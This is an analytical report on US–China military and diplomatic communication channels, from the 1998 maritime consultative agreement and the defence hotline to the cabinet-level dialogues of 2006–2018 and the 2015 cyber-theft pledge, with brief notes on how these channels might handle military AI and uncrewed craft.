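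The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the success of the 1972 agreement partly to the fact that it was managed by naval officers, some of whom might have to enforce it at sea, and not by career diplomats. Redden and Saunders found that the MMCA working groups looked much like the Soviet-American ones, with experienced officers up to the rank of junior admiral. Deputy chiefs of staff of the Chinese navy led their side in 2002 and in 2017, when they met officers from the American fleet and air forces in the Pacific, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *USPACOM Representatives Work with Chinese Counterparts at Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2017). These delegations don't suggest that the Chinese talks failed because political officers ran them. The officers lacked the authority to settle an argument about where American ships could go.

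That argument is probably the main reason for the difference. A coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which normally extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and most other countries treat these waters as international for military purposes. China considers foreign military surveillance there hostile and illegal. The 1998 agreement avoided the issue by referring to forces "operating in accordance with international law", a phrase each government could interpret as supporting its own position.

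A Chinese crew that came dangerously close to an American surveillance ship may have done so on purpose. Redden and Saunders argue that China harassed these ships to make surveillance harder and riskier for Washington, and that Chinese leaders thought they could control any escalation. A meeting about safe distances can do little to prevent such harassment, because the danger is what puts pressure on Washington.

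Moscow had different interests in 1972. Redden and Saunders attribute the earlier agreement to three conditions: both governments feared that an incident might escalate, both navies were increasingly doing the same kind of surveillance, and political relations were improving. The Soviets wanted to sail near foreign coasts themselves, so they had little reason to dispute the right to do so. In 2012 Redden and Saunders expected that China's navy might come to a similar view over the next 10 to 15 years as it operated farther from home. Most of that period has passed and the Chinese navy now operates much farther away, but its complaints in 2025 show that Beijing still objects.

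Pedrozo, who argued against an incidents agreement with China, raises a more practical difficulty. Much of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies and from civilian boats, which rules for navies would not have covered. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency stop. Some of his other reasons are out of date, such as that an agreement would flatter a navy with no aircraft carriers, since China has now commissioned several. But the objection about civilian boats still holds, and a government could use uncrewed boats in the same way by giving them to a civilian agency.

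Some of the 1972 rules would fit uncrewed craft better than others. A destroyer's crew can see whether a drone boat is keeping its distance or heading straight at them, whatever software controls it. But the agreement addressed the commanders of ships and aircraft, and a drone boat has no commander aboard to answer a signal or notice that the other crew is alarmed. Negotiators would have to decide who is responsible for the boat's behaviour and how quickly that person must be reachable.

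### The hotline and the other defence channels

The United States and China have several other military channels. At the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, officials from the two defence ministries discuss policy, a broader subject than the MMCA talks cover. In 2014 the ministries also signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, alongside the one on encounters. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, notes that both memoranda came in a tense year, after the United States had charged Chinese hackers with alleged links to the army. A Crisis Communications Working Group followed in 2020, another tense year. China evidently sometimes agrees to crisis measures even when relations are poor.

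The two ministries also have a secure line for audio and video calls, the Defense Telephone Link, which dates from a 2008 agreement. It is nicknamed the "hotline", but neither side can count on an immediate answer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex to the 2014 memorandum on notification, sets out the procedure. The side requesting a call normally gives 48 hours' written notice, with the reason for the call and the names of both speakers. The other side has 24 hours to accept or refuse. In a crisis, either side may request a call without notice, and if the person requested is unavailable, the other side may offer somebody else.

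The mechanism is voluntary. Its officials are supposed to review the past year's calls and requests at the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. If the talks take place, the review might embarrass a government that never answers. A delay in answering could matter more in an accident involving AI than it did with older weapons. If a swarm of drones flew at a warship, the commander would have only minutes to find out whether anyone had ordered it.

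### Suspension in 2022 and resumption

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing halted the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the MMCA meetings and phone calls between senior regional commanders, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* (2023). The decision was about Taiwan and had little to do with anything that had happened in the talks. Halting them was an easy way for Beijing to show its anger, because it would lose no trade or territory and could restart the meetings whenever it liked.

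On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon said that Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry said publicly that it had refused because the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, although people often describe the call as unanswered. The 2015 annex allows either side to refuse a call, and because China chose to do so, more staff or better equipment would have made no difference.

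At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore high-level military talks. The agreement included a channel between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese commanders responsible for operations near Taiwan and Japan and in the South China Sea (Teng and Abbugao, AFP, 2024). The MMCA working group met in Honolulu in early April 2024, for the first time since December 2021 (Joint Forces News, 2024). Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation, called the MMCA his command's "primary means" of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World's *US China resume negotiations on operational safety*.

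Contacts between ministers remained less dependable. In November 2024 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in a year in the restored talks, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. The annual MMCA meeting went ahead that month. Meetings between mid-ranking officers about collisions attract less attention than meetings between ministers, so Beijing gains less by cancelling them. However, it did halt the MMCA meetings in August 2022, so their low profile protects them only to a limited extent.

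### The military channels agreed in 2025

Dong met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (as the Trump administration calls the defence secretary), in Malaysia at the end of October 2025. The next day, Hegseth announced that they had agreed to create direct channels between the two armed forces so that officers could keep incidents from escalating. The two sides would meet again to finalise the details, according to The Watch, a journal that covers military affairs. Pritchett (2025) reported the announcement under the headline *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*, which made it sound newer than it was. The two ministries had had a telephone link for 17 years, and the regional commanders already had their own channel. Hegseth did not explain what the new channels would do that the existing ones didn't.

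In 2026 the meetings continued on schedule. The MMCA working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, two weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. In early September, China's defence ministry reported that General Yang Zhibin, who commands Chinese forces facing Taiwan, had led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada. The delegation also met separately with the Americans there. These details come from *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report doesn't mention AI or uncrewed craft in connection with either the May talks or the annual meeting in Shanghai in November.

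### The crisis memorandum of September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026). As of 5 December, there is no known report that they have signed it, and neither government has published a draft.

The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side. Her counterpart was Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, but does not report that they signed anything. The American account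 calls the meeting annual, while the Chinese defence ministry counts it as the fourth. If this is the same group the two countries created in 2020, it has met less than once a year.

The people at this meeting fit the description of political officers much better than the MMCA delegations do. Carras works on policy and Wang on relations with foreign militaries. They are well placed to agree on who should call whom, but writing rules for how drones behave near ships would require people who operate both.

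By mid-November the two governments were still negotiating the memorandum and hoped to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*, which cited unnamed sources in the *South China Morning Post*. This account is second-hand, but it fits the outcome, since the Shenzhen summit ended without any announcement of a signing. The next day, the *Global Times* listed the year's military exchanges at some length without mentioning the memorandum. China had publicised the promise to sign, so it would probably have publicised the signature too.

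Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the memorandum covers AI or uncrewed systems. The Chinese summary in September was only a page long and, as ABC News noted, light on details. AsiaOne's report of the November understanding on military AI did not connect it with the memorandum. A general clause about accidents at sea could still apply to a drone ship, whether or not the drafters had one in mind, so we can't know whether the memorandum covers such systems until somebody publishes the text.

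The existing channels could already take up military AI. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends adapting the MMCA, the policy talks and the telephone link for this purpose. The 1998 agreement lets the two sides discuss any aspect of safety at sea if both agree, so a first discussion of uncrewed ships would need no new document. The MMCA delegations agreed in Shanghai on topics for their 2027 working group but have not disclosed them.

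Hegseth may also go to China. On 13 November a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that he and the head of US Pacific Command might visit soon. Spokesperson Chen Xi said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). A visit would be an obvious occasion to sign the memorandum, and Hegseth and Dong could also decide whether it applies to uncrewed ships and aircraft.

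## US–China cabinet-level dialogues from 2006 to 2018

In June 2017 and November 2018, the US secretaries of state and defense met jointly with China's top diplomat and a senior general. These two meetings, called the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, are the closest precedent for the session on military AI that Lyons proposed. They were the last in a series of cabinet-level talks that began with economics in 2006 and grew so large that the Trump administration split them up.

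### From economics to nearly everything

Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao created the Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED) in September 2006. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led the US side, and a vice premier, first Wu Yi and then Wang Qishan, led the Chinese side. The 2026 trade consultations also pair a Treasury secretary with a vice premier. Cabinet members met twice a year in the SED and officials followed up in between, according to USINFO's *Broad U.S.-China Dialogue Advances Toward Long-Term Goals*. An article on Project Syndicate explained that the presidents wanted a senior forum above the two governments' many existing economic dialogues, not a replacement for them.

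Congress judged the SED mainly by whether China let its currency rise. After the May 2007 round, the American delegation had "a few trophy deliverables" to show, while Congress "seethed" about the exchange rate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *After the SED*. According to a Cato Institute commentary, however, the founders had never meant the SED to produce quick fixes, and there had been some progress on every American complaint.

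Barack Obama and Hu announced a broader version, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), in London on 1 April 2009. Wilder (2009), in *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, argued that top officials needed to meet regularly because presidential summits were "too infrequent and too brief" for strategic questions. The secretary of state joined the treasury secretary as co-chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), State ran a "strategic track" on politics and security, and Treasury ran an "economic track". The secretaries' Chinese counterparts were a state councillor (a rank between minister and vice premier) and a vice premier.

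The S&ED met once a year until 2016, eight times in all. More than 150 Chinese officials came to Washington for the first round in July 2009, according to the U.S. State Department's *Preview of the First Joint Meeting* (2009). None of the four chairs was in charge of any armed forces.

### The round of July 2014

The sixth round took place in Beijing on 9 and 10 July 2014, amid disputes over hacking and a Chinese oil rig in waters that Vietnam also claims. In May, the US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American companies, and Beijing had responded by suspending the two countries' cyber working group.

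*Still Treading Water, the Sixth S&ED* (Glaser, 2014) describes the meetings in detail. On 8 July, diplomats and officers held separate security talks, and companies and research institutes signed agreements on eight climate projects. Xi Jinping opened the round with a speech the next day. Secretary of State John Kerry and State Councillor Yang Jiechi led the strategic track, where Kerry pressed China about the South China Sea and Yang accused Washington of emboldening small countries against it. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew and Vice Premier Wang Yang led the economic track. All four chaired a joint session on climate change, and Xi received the senior Americans at the end.

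The strategic track produced a list of 116 "outcomes". The economic track added more than 90 items, and parallel talks on education, culture and sport added another 104. Two days is too short to negotiate more than 300 points, so departments must have settled most of them beforehand.

The table sorts nine of the strategic outcomes in the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014).

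| New commitments | Repeated commitments | Plans to keep talking |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Develop rules for encounters at sea and in the air "as soon as possible" | Hold the next security talks just before the next S&ED |
| Sign an addendum on supply-chain security and carry out more joint checks | Seek the removal of nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula | Bring the two governments' legal advisers together in October |
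| Tighten controls on the ivory trade | Continue joint customs training | Explore longer visas for tourists, business travellers and students |

Of the first 32 items on the list, roughly four are new commitments, fourteen repeat or continue older ones, and fourteen mainly promise more talks. Some could be classified differently. The new working group, for instance, is also a plan to talk.

The July list turned out to be a bad guide to what would matter, so these proportions may make the round look worse than it was. *Summit Provides Renewed Momentum for Better Ties* (Glaser and Vitello, 2015) reports that Obama and Xi announced agreements on visas, climate change and military confidence-building measures when they met that November. In July the visa item had been only a promise to explore proposals, and the military item had repeated an existing aim. Daniel Russel, the State Department's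 senior official for East Asia, later credited the July round with "teeing up progress" on the climate deal. The presidents' meeting probably helped as much, since it gave officials a deadline.

Other items never reached that stage. The two sides agreed to intensify negotiations on an investment treaty, after promising to continue them in each of the previous five rounds, but they still had no treaty when Obama left office. They also could not agree to restart the cyber working group.

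By 2015 the S&ED had become one of several steps towards a summit. Kerry went to Beijing in mid-May, where he met Xi and General Fan Changlong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The seventh round followed in Washington in June, and National Security Adviser Susan Rice flew to China at the end of August to settle the planned outcomes of Xi's September state visit. Glaser and Vitello (2015), in *The Run-up to Xi Jinping’s State Visit*, counted 127 items on that year's strategic list, eleven more than the year before.

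### The Strategic Security Dialogue

The two governments added a smaller forum in 2011, the Strategic Security Dialogue (SSD), which brought diplomats and military officers together below cabinet rank. It usually met just before the S&ED. In 2014 Deputy Secretary of State William Burns and Executive Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Yesui chaired it. Christine Wormuth, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Lieutenant General Wang Guanzhong, a deputy chief of China's general staff, also took part. They discussed maritime security, nuclear and space issues, cyberspace, risk reduction and Taiwan.

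This group was better suited to discussing weapons than the S&ED's chairs, and its agenda was close to the subjects that military AI now affects. It seems to have achieved little. Published accounts of the fifth round, in June 2015, called it "candid" and "constructive" but gave little other detail. Sources told Glaser and Vitello that it had been mostly an exchange of talking points and had not narrowed differences on any issue. Outsiders can't easily check this, and privacy may have allowed some useful questions that nobody reported. But a deputy who brings agreed talking points usually lacks the authority to depart from them, even when a general is also at the talks.

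### The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue of June 2017

In April 2017, at Mar-a-Lago in Florida, Trump and Xi agreed to replace the S&ED with four dialogues, one on diplomacy and security, one on economics, one on law enforcement and cyber issues, and one on social and cultural exchanges. In the U.S. State Department's *Previewing the U.S.-China Diplomatic and Security Dialogue* (2017), Susan Thornton, then the acting assistant secretary of state for East Asia, said the S&ED had become "overburdened with ceremony" and covered too many subjects to get far with any of them. She said the administration wanted fewer subjects and "authoritative input from key decision makers" in Beijing.

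Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and Defense Secretary James Mattis hosted the first session in Washington on 21 June. Yang Jiechi came with General Fang Fenghui, who headed China's Joint Staff Department and belonged to the Central Military Commission. These posts gave Fang a more direct role in running the armed forces than a defence ministry official would have had. However, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *First China-US Diplomatic and Security Dialogue Held in Washington D.C* (2017) names Yang as the Chinese co-chair and says only that Fang attended.

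The one-day event ran from the morning through lunch and resumed with a small dinner after an afternoon break. North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes were the top priority, followed by the South China Sea, the fight against Islamic State and relations between the two militaries. Mattis called the event a "unique opportunity" for "philosophical-level discussions" (Ferdinando, 2017, *U.S., China Affirm North Korean Threat, Mattis Says*).

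China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) published a list of agreed points, most of which would fall into the table's second and third columns. The two sides repeated their aim of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula and their promise to carry out the two military memoranda of 2014. They also agreed to exchange visits by defence ministers soon, to consult on outer space and on norms for cyberspace, and to explore new confidence-building measures. The only task with a deadline was to identify, by the end of 2017, what African peacekeeping forces lacked. In its longer account, the ministry added China's own positions on Taiwan, Tibet and an American missile defence system in South Korea.

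During Trump's visit to Beijing in November 2017, he and Xi committed their governments to hold exchanges on space security, cyberspace and nonproliferation before the dialogue's next round, according to a White House statement. They also planned for Mattis to visit China in 2018 and for a senior Chinese military delegation to visit the United States. The dialogue was nominally a channel between summits, but its second round did not take place until November 2018. Thornton had thought it might happen before the end of 2017.

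### Who postponed the second round

Beijing was due to host the second round in mid-October 2018, but the plan fell through at the end of September. A senior American official said China had cancelled, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying called the American version "very irresponsible" and said Washington had asked for the delay, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Blames U.S. for Delay in Security Talks* (2018).

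A defence official's account in AFP's *Mattis trip to Beijing canceled* (2018) helps reconcile these claims. According to the official, China declined to make Defence Minister Wei Fenghe available to meet Mattis, and the decision to cancel the trip then came mainly from the American side.

The reason for the postponement is less clear. Matthew Pennington of the Associated Press noted that it followed new American arms sales to Taiwan and a near-collision between American and Chinese ships in the South China Sea on 30 September. If the official quoted in VOA's *Pentagon Cancels Talks With China Amid Rising Tensions* had the timing right, the Pentagon had already decided by then not to take part, so the near-collision can't have been the original cause. It did give the two defence chiefs something urgent to discuss when they had no meeting.

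### The session of November 2018

The talks took place in Washington instead, on 9 November. Mattis and Yang were the only principals left from the first session. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had replaced Tillerson, and Wei now represented the military, this time as a co-chair. Eight Chinese officials attended, half of them in uniform, according to AFP's *US, China meet to explore path forward from tensions* (2018). The S&ED had drawn much larger Chinese delegations.

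Both sides said they were preparing for the meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Argentina a few weeks later. At their joint press conference, transcribed in the U.S. State Department's *Press Availability* (2018), Pompeo also raised North Korea, Iran's oil exports, the South China Sea, Taiwan and China's treatment of Muslims. Yang replied on most of these and asked the United States to stop sending ships and aircraft close to islands that China claims. Wei said that China would defend its claim to Taiwan "at any cost".

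There was less on military restraint. Mattis said that Washington was committed to finalising a framework for crisis communication between the two militaries, and that he wanted to keep exploring cooperation on space, cyber and nuclear capabilities. A reporter asked whether the Americans had raised arms control with China, because Trump planned to leave the INF Treaty and had given China's missiles as one reason. Pompeo answered that they had not spent time on it in detail, though he may have preferred not to discuss it in public. By his account, the officials best placed to discuss limits on weapons had mostly talked about other things while a major arms treaty was collapsing.

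The session did produce some results. Mattis had made an official visit in June, and Wei's trip also counted as one, which completed the exchange the presidents had planned. Wei and Mattis also met separately that afternoon. But the two militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on the crisis framework in late 2026.

### Why the series stopped

No third round followed, and neither government is known to have explained why. The four principals had announced no date for another meeting, so there was none to cancel. Mattis resigned in December 2018, leaving Yang as the only remaining principal who had attended both rounds. The trade war is a plausible reason, though it was already well under way when the second round took place in November 2018.

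The lack of any known permanent staff or working group probably mattered more. The dialogue could continue only if four busy officials, or their successors, all wanted another session at the same time. The SCC's commissioners had a treaty obliging them to meet and an unfinished list of cases. The nearest equivalent in the US–China dialogue was the presidents' instruction to hold exchanges on space and cyberspace, which applied only until the next round.

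Talks below cabinet level lasted longer. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks reached their 19th round in December 2025, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). A US deputy assistant secretary and a Chinese major general led them. Beijing suspended the talks in 2022, but the two sides had an established series to resume.

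### Dialogue for its own sake

Critics of all these meetings argued that they rewarded governments for turning up. A minister who attends can publish a list of agreements whatever happens in the talks, and a government that doesn't want to act can promise another meeting. In 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton failed to persuade Beijing to act over North Korea's sinking of a South Korean warship, and the economic track made no apparent progress either. The Jamestown Foundation's *U.S.-China Strategic & Economic Dialogue* complained that the Treasury's eight-page fact sheet still gave the impression of agreement on every major issue. The economist Stephen Roach dismissed the 2014 round as "a series of speeches and tightly scripted talking points".

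A commentator in China Daily (2010) replied that agreements and concessions were the wrong measure of success, but conceded that the 2010 round had not focused on sensitive matters such as the exchange rate, because the two sides disagreed about them. That rather supports the critics. If hard subjects stay off the agenda, a friendly meeting is little evidence of whether the two governments can settle them.

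The fullest defence of the S&ED is *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), published by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. The National Committee's researchers and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, followed up nearly 1,000 commitments that the two countries had made between 2010 and 2016. They concluded that China had kept the vast majority, and that the S&ED had helped with the financial crisis, climate change and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Thornton had explained in 2017, on behalf of the Trump administration, why the S&ED had to end. By 2021 she directed the National Committee's work on Asia-Pacific security and defended the dialogue's record. These positions can be consistent, since a dialogue can be useful even if it is overloaded.

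The audit is good evidence that the talks achieved something, but the high rate of kept promises is less impressive because many were promises to meet again. The successes it highlights were also mostly in fields where both countries stood to gain and neither had to give up a military advantage, so they don't show that a similar forum could agree on limits to weapons.

Participants and their defenders also claimed that personal relationships helped to move policy. That is plausible for Yang, who dealt with successive American secretaries of state for years, but those relationships didn't keep the October 2018 meeting on schedule. Another of their claims was that a fixed date forces each government to finish its own work. The strongest evidence for this is the November 2014 agreements, though the deadline for those was a summit, not a cabinet-level dialogue. The S&ED provided a date every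 year for the investment treaty, but the two governments never concluded the treaty.

Advocates also valued the talks as a way to learn about problems early. Kerry and Yang discussed their dispute over the South China Sea in July 2014. On 19 August, a Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of an American patrol aircraft near Hainan, according to the Pentagon. Both governments knew about the problem, but neither had changed its conduct. Kerry also warned Yang plainly about cyber theft in June 2015, but that round ended without an agreement on rules. By the end of August, the Obama administration was reportedly considering sanctions, with Xi's state visit less than a month away.

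## The 2015 US–China cyber theft pledge and its follow-up meetings

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets to benefit its own businesses. A new ministerial dialogue to follow up on the pledge met three times by the end of 2016. This arrangement is the closest precedent for what Lyons proposed on military AI, because the leaders set a limit on the use of software and ministers were responsible for reviewing it. Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply, but the fall began more than a year before the pledge. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

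### The working group and the indictment

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of theft from Western companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, Mandiant's later owner. Two months later, the US and China set up a Cyber Working Group. Christopher Painter of the State Department and Dai Bing of China's foreign ministry led it, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. When the group first met, in Washington on 8 July, both sides had accusations to make, because Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had just told a Hong Kong newspaper that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had run more than 61,000 hacking operations around the world.

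The working group, which the two governments had created to discuss hacking, included both military and civilian officials, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, and published evidence of the hacking. Beijing denied the charges, accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity" and suspended the group after ten months, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). The Soviet and American commissioners in Geneva had avoided such a breakdown by keeping their accusations private.

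### The sanctions threat and Meng's visit

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze foreign hackers' American property, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* explains. In June US officials said Chinese hackers had taken the background checks of more than 22 million current and former federal employees. On 30 August the *Washington Post* reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. Pacific Forum (2016), a research institute in Hawaii, thought officials had timed the leak to force Beijing to act before Xi's state visit in late September.

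Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, to Washington as Xi's special envoy. He stayed from 9 to 12 September and met Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, FBI Director James Comey and National Security Adviser Susan Rice, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015).

According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the two sides still had no text on Meng's last night in Washington, so junior Chinese officials hurried to an office building beside the White House at 9 p.m. A problem at the Secret Service gate kept them out. They moved to a Marriott hotel, where about two dozen people exchanged drafts until 3 a.m. The Americans wanted Xi to promise publicly that China would not help companies steal. That demand nearly ended the talks because China had always denied stealing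 anything. Xi made the promise in a speech to business leaders in Seattle, and the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

Two former US officials who took part in the talks told the newspaper that China gave in because it feared sanctions would spoil the visit. They had an interest in crediting American pressure, but the speed of Meng's trip supports their account. But according to Fortune (2015), an anonymous official said at the time that the two sides had not really agreed about sanctions and wanted to avoid "casting a shadow" over the visit.

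### What the two governments promised

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) both contain these words, and their versions of the sentence differ only in which country comes first. An American official raising a suspected breach could therefore quote China's own text, which would not be possible with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

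The promise applied only to governments and to hackers they knowingly supported. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015), Obama said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, which Obama said he understood. To deal with private hackers, the two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity coming from their territory, and to help investigate it.

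The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Obama and Xi tacitly accepted that such spying would continue, according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021). The theft of the 22 million personnel records would therefore not have broken the pledge unless someone had used the records to help a company.

Neither leader explained how to tell commercial theft from security espionage. FireEye often saw hackers take data that could serve both purposes, such as navigation technology, and could not classify the theft without knowing who eventually used the data. In *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, Segal and Laskai add that hacking a defence contractor might not breach the pledge. Burke notes that the first Trump administration blurred the boundary further by treating economic security as part of national security. Beijing could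 adopt the same reasoning if Washington applied it to steel or semiconductors.

The United States gave up very little in the pledge. Obama said at the news conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so only China had to change its behaviour. The same was largely true of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, since the United States already had a policy of human control.

Two months later, G20 leaders adopted the narrow promise in almost the same words at their summit in Turkey. China also signed similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada.

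### The ministers' dialogue

Obama and Xi also told ministers to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and an official of ministerial rank would lead the Chinese side. Lynch and Johnson, the two American chairs, called the dialogue a "means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld" in a joint statement.

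The ministers' main job was to review how quickly and how well each government had answered the other's requests for help with intrusions. If a request got stuck, officials could take it to a higher level through a hotline. The published terms gave the hotline only this purpose, although the Los Angeles Times described it as a line for emergencies such as a catastrophic series of hacks.

| Date and place | Chairs | Main results |
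|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2015, Washington | Attorney General Loretta Lynch, Johnson, and Minister of Public Security Guo Shengkun | Guidelines on what a request should contain and how soon to answer it; plans for an exercise and the hotline |
| 14 June 2016, Beijing | Under Secretary of Homeland Security Suzanne Spaulding and Guo | Work plan for the hotline; plans for a second exercise and regular meetings of network experts |
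| 7 December 2016, Washington | Lynch, Johnson and Guo | Launch of the hotline; continued status reports on shared cases; a renewed commitment to the pledge |

In April 2016, between the first two rounds, officials held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented incident. It was meant to show each side how the other's agencies worked and what they were authorized to do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) records that both sides found it "informative and effective".

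Lynch and Johnson missed the Beijing round, held nine months after the summit, because of the investigation into a mass shooting in Orlando, and Spaulding took their place. She told reporters that she was "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" for exchanging information and looked forward to permanent ones, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016).

The dialogue also covered subjects that were easier to agree on, including online child pornography, email fraud and illegal gun sales, which gave the police on both sides a reason to keep talking. None of the three published summaries mentions a complaint that either government had broken the pledge. The ministers may have discussed such complaints privately, but outsiders can't tell whether they reviewed the limit their presidents had set.

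The armed forces were again absent from the talks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists neither country's defence ministry among the agencies at the first round, although the five men Washington had charged were army officers. China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian spy agency, did attend. A separate group of senior experts, which first met in 2016, discussed rules for state behaviour in cyberspace.

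At the third round, the ministers recommended meeting once a year instead of twice and planned a fourth round for 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). In 2017 Trump and Xi moved the subject into their new dialogue on law enforcement and cyber issues. By 2018 Washington was pursuing its complaints about hacking mainly through tariffs and criminal charges.

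### How far the theft fell

The best-known figures come from FireEye, which studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It used data from its customers' networks and from break-ins it had investigated, going back to early 2013. It counted a "compromise" each time a group remotely entered a victim's network, and found 262, including 182 in American networks. FireEye linked the hackers to China through evidence such as their tools, working hours, targets and the language settings in their software.

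FireEye recorded more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures probably count each intrusion in every month it remained active, because otherwise they would add up to far more than 262. If so, they show how many networks the hackers were inside each month rather than how many they newly entered. The figures for the last few months may also be too low, since companies often discover intruders late.

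Even so, late discovery alone could not explain such a large fall. Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike, a rival security company, told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that Chinese hacking of American companies had dropped by more than 90 per cent in a year and a half. But between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, apparently to send them out of the network.

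The hacking increased again after 2016. Segal and Laskai report that in November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the GPS company Trimble. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) described the theft as increasingly frequent and sophisticated. The office was using these findings to justify tariffs, so it had a reason to present China's record in the worst light.

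Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, gave a more balanced assessment that month. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and compliance was "not black and white". His assessment is probably the fairest summary of the first three years. In 2021, Burke found that the understanding had eroded, and suggested that Xi may have seen it as a personal promise to Obama that ended when Trump became president.

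### Why it fell

FireEye's data show a decline from mid-2014, so the 2015 pledge can't have started it. The charges against the five officers came in May 2014, which fits the timing much better. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and later FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline partly to the charges and to the embarrassment caused by Mandiant's 2013 report, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

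Xi was also taking tighter control of the armed forces. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to stop officers from using state hackers to enrich themselves and their friends. The army's main cyber reorganisation, which put its hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to explain the first drop. But the anti-corruption campaign had begun years earlier and could have made officers more careful.

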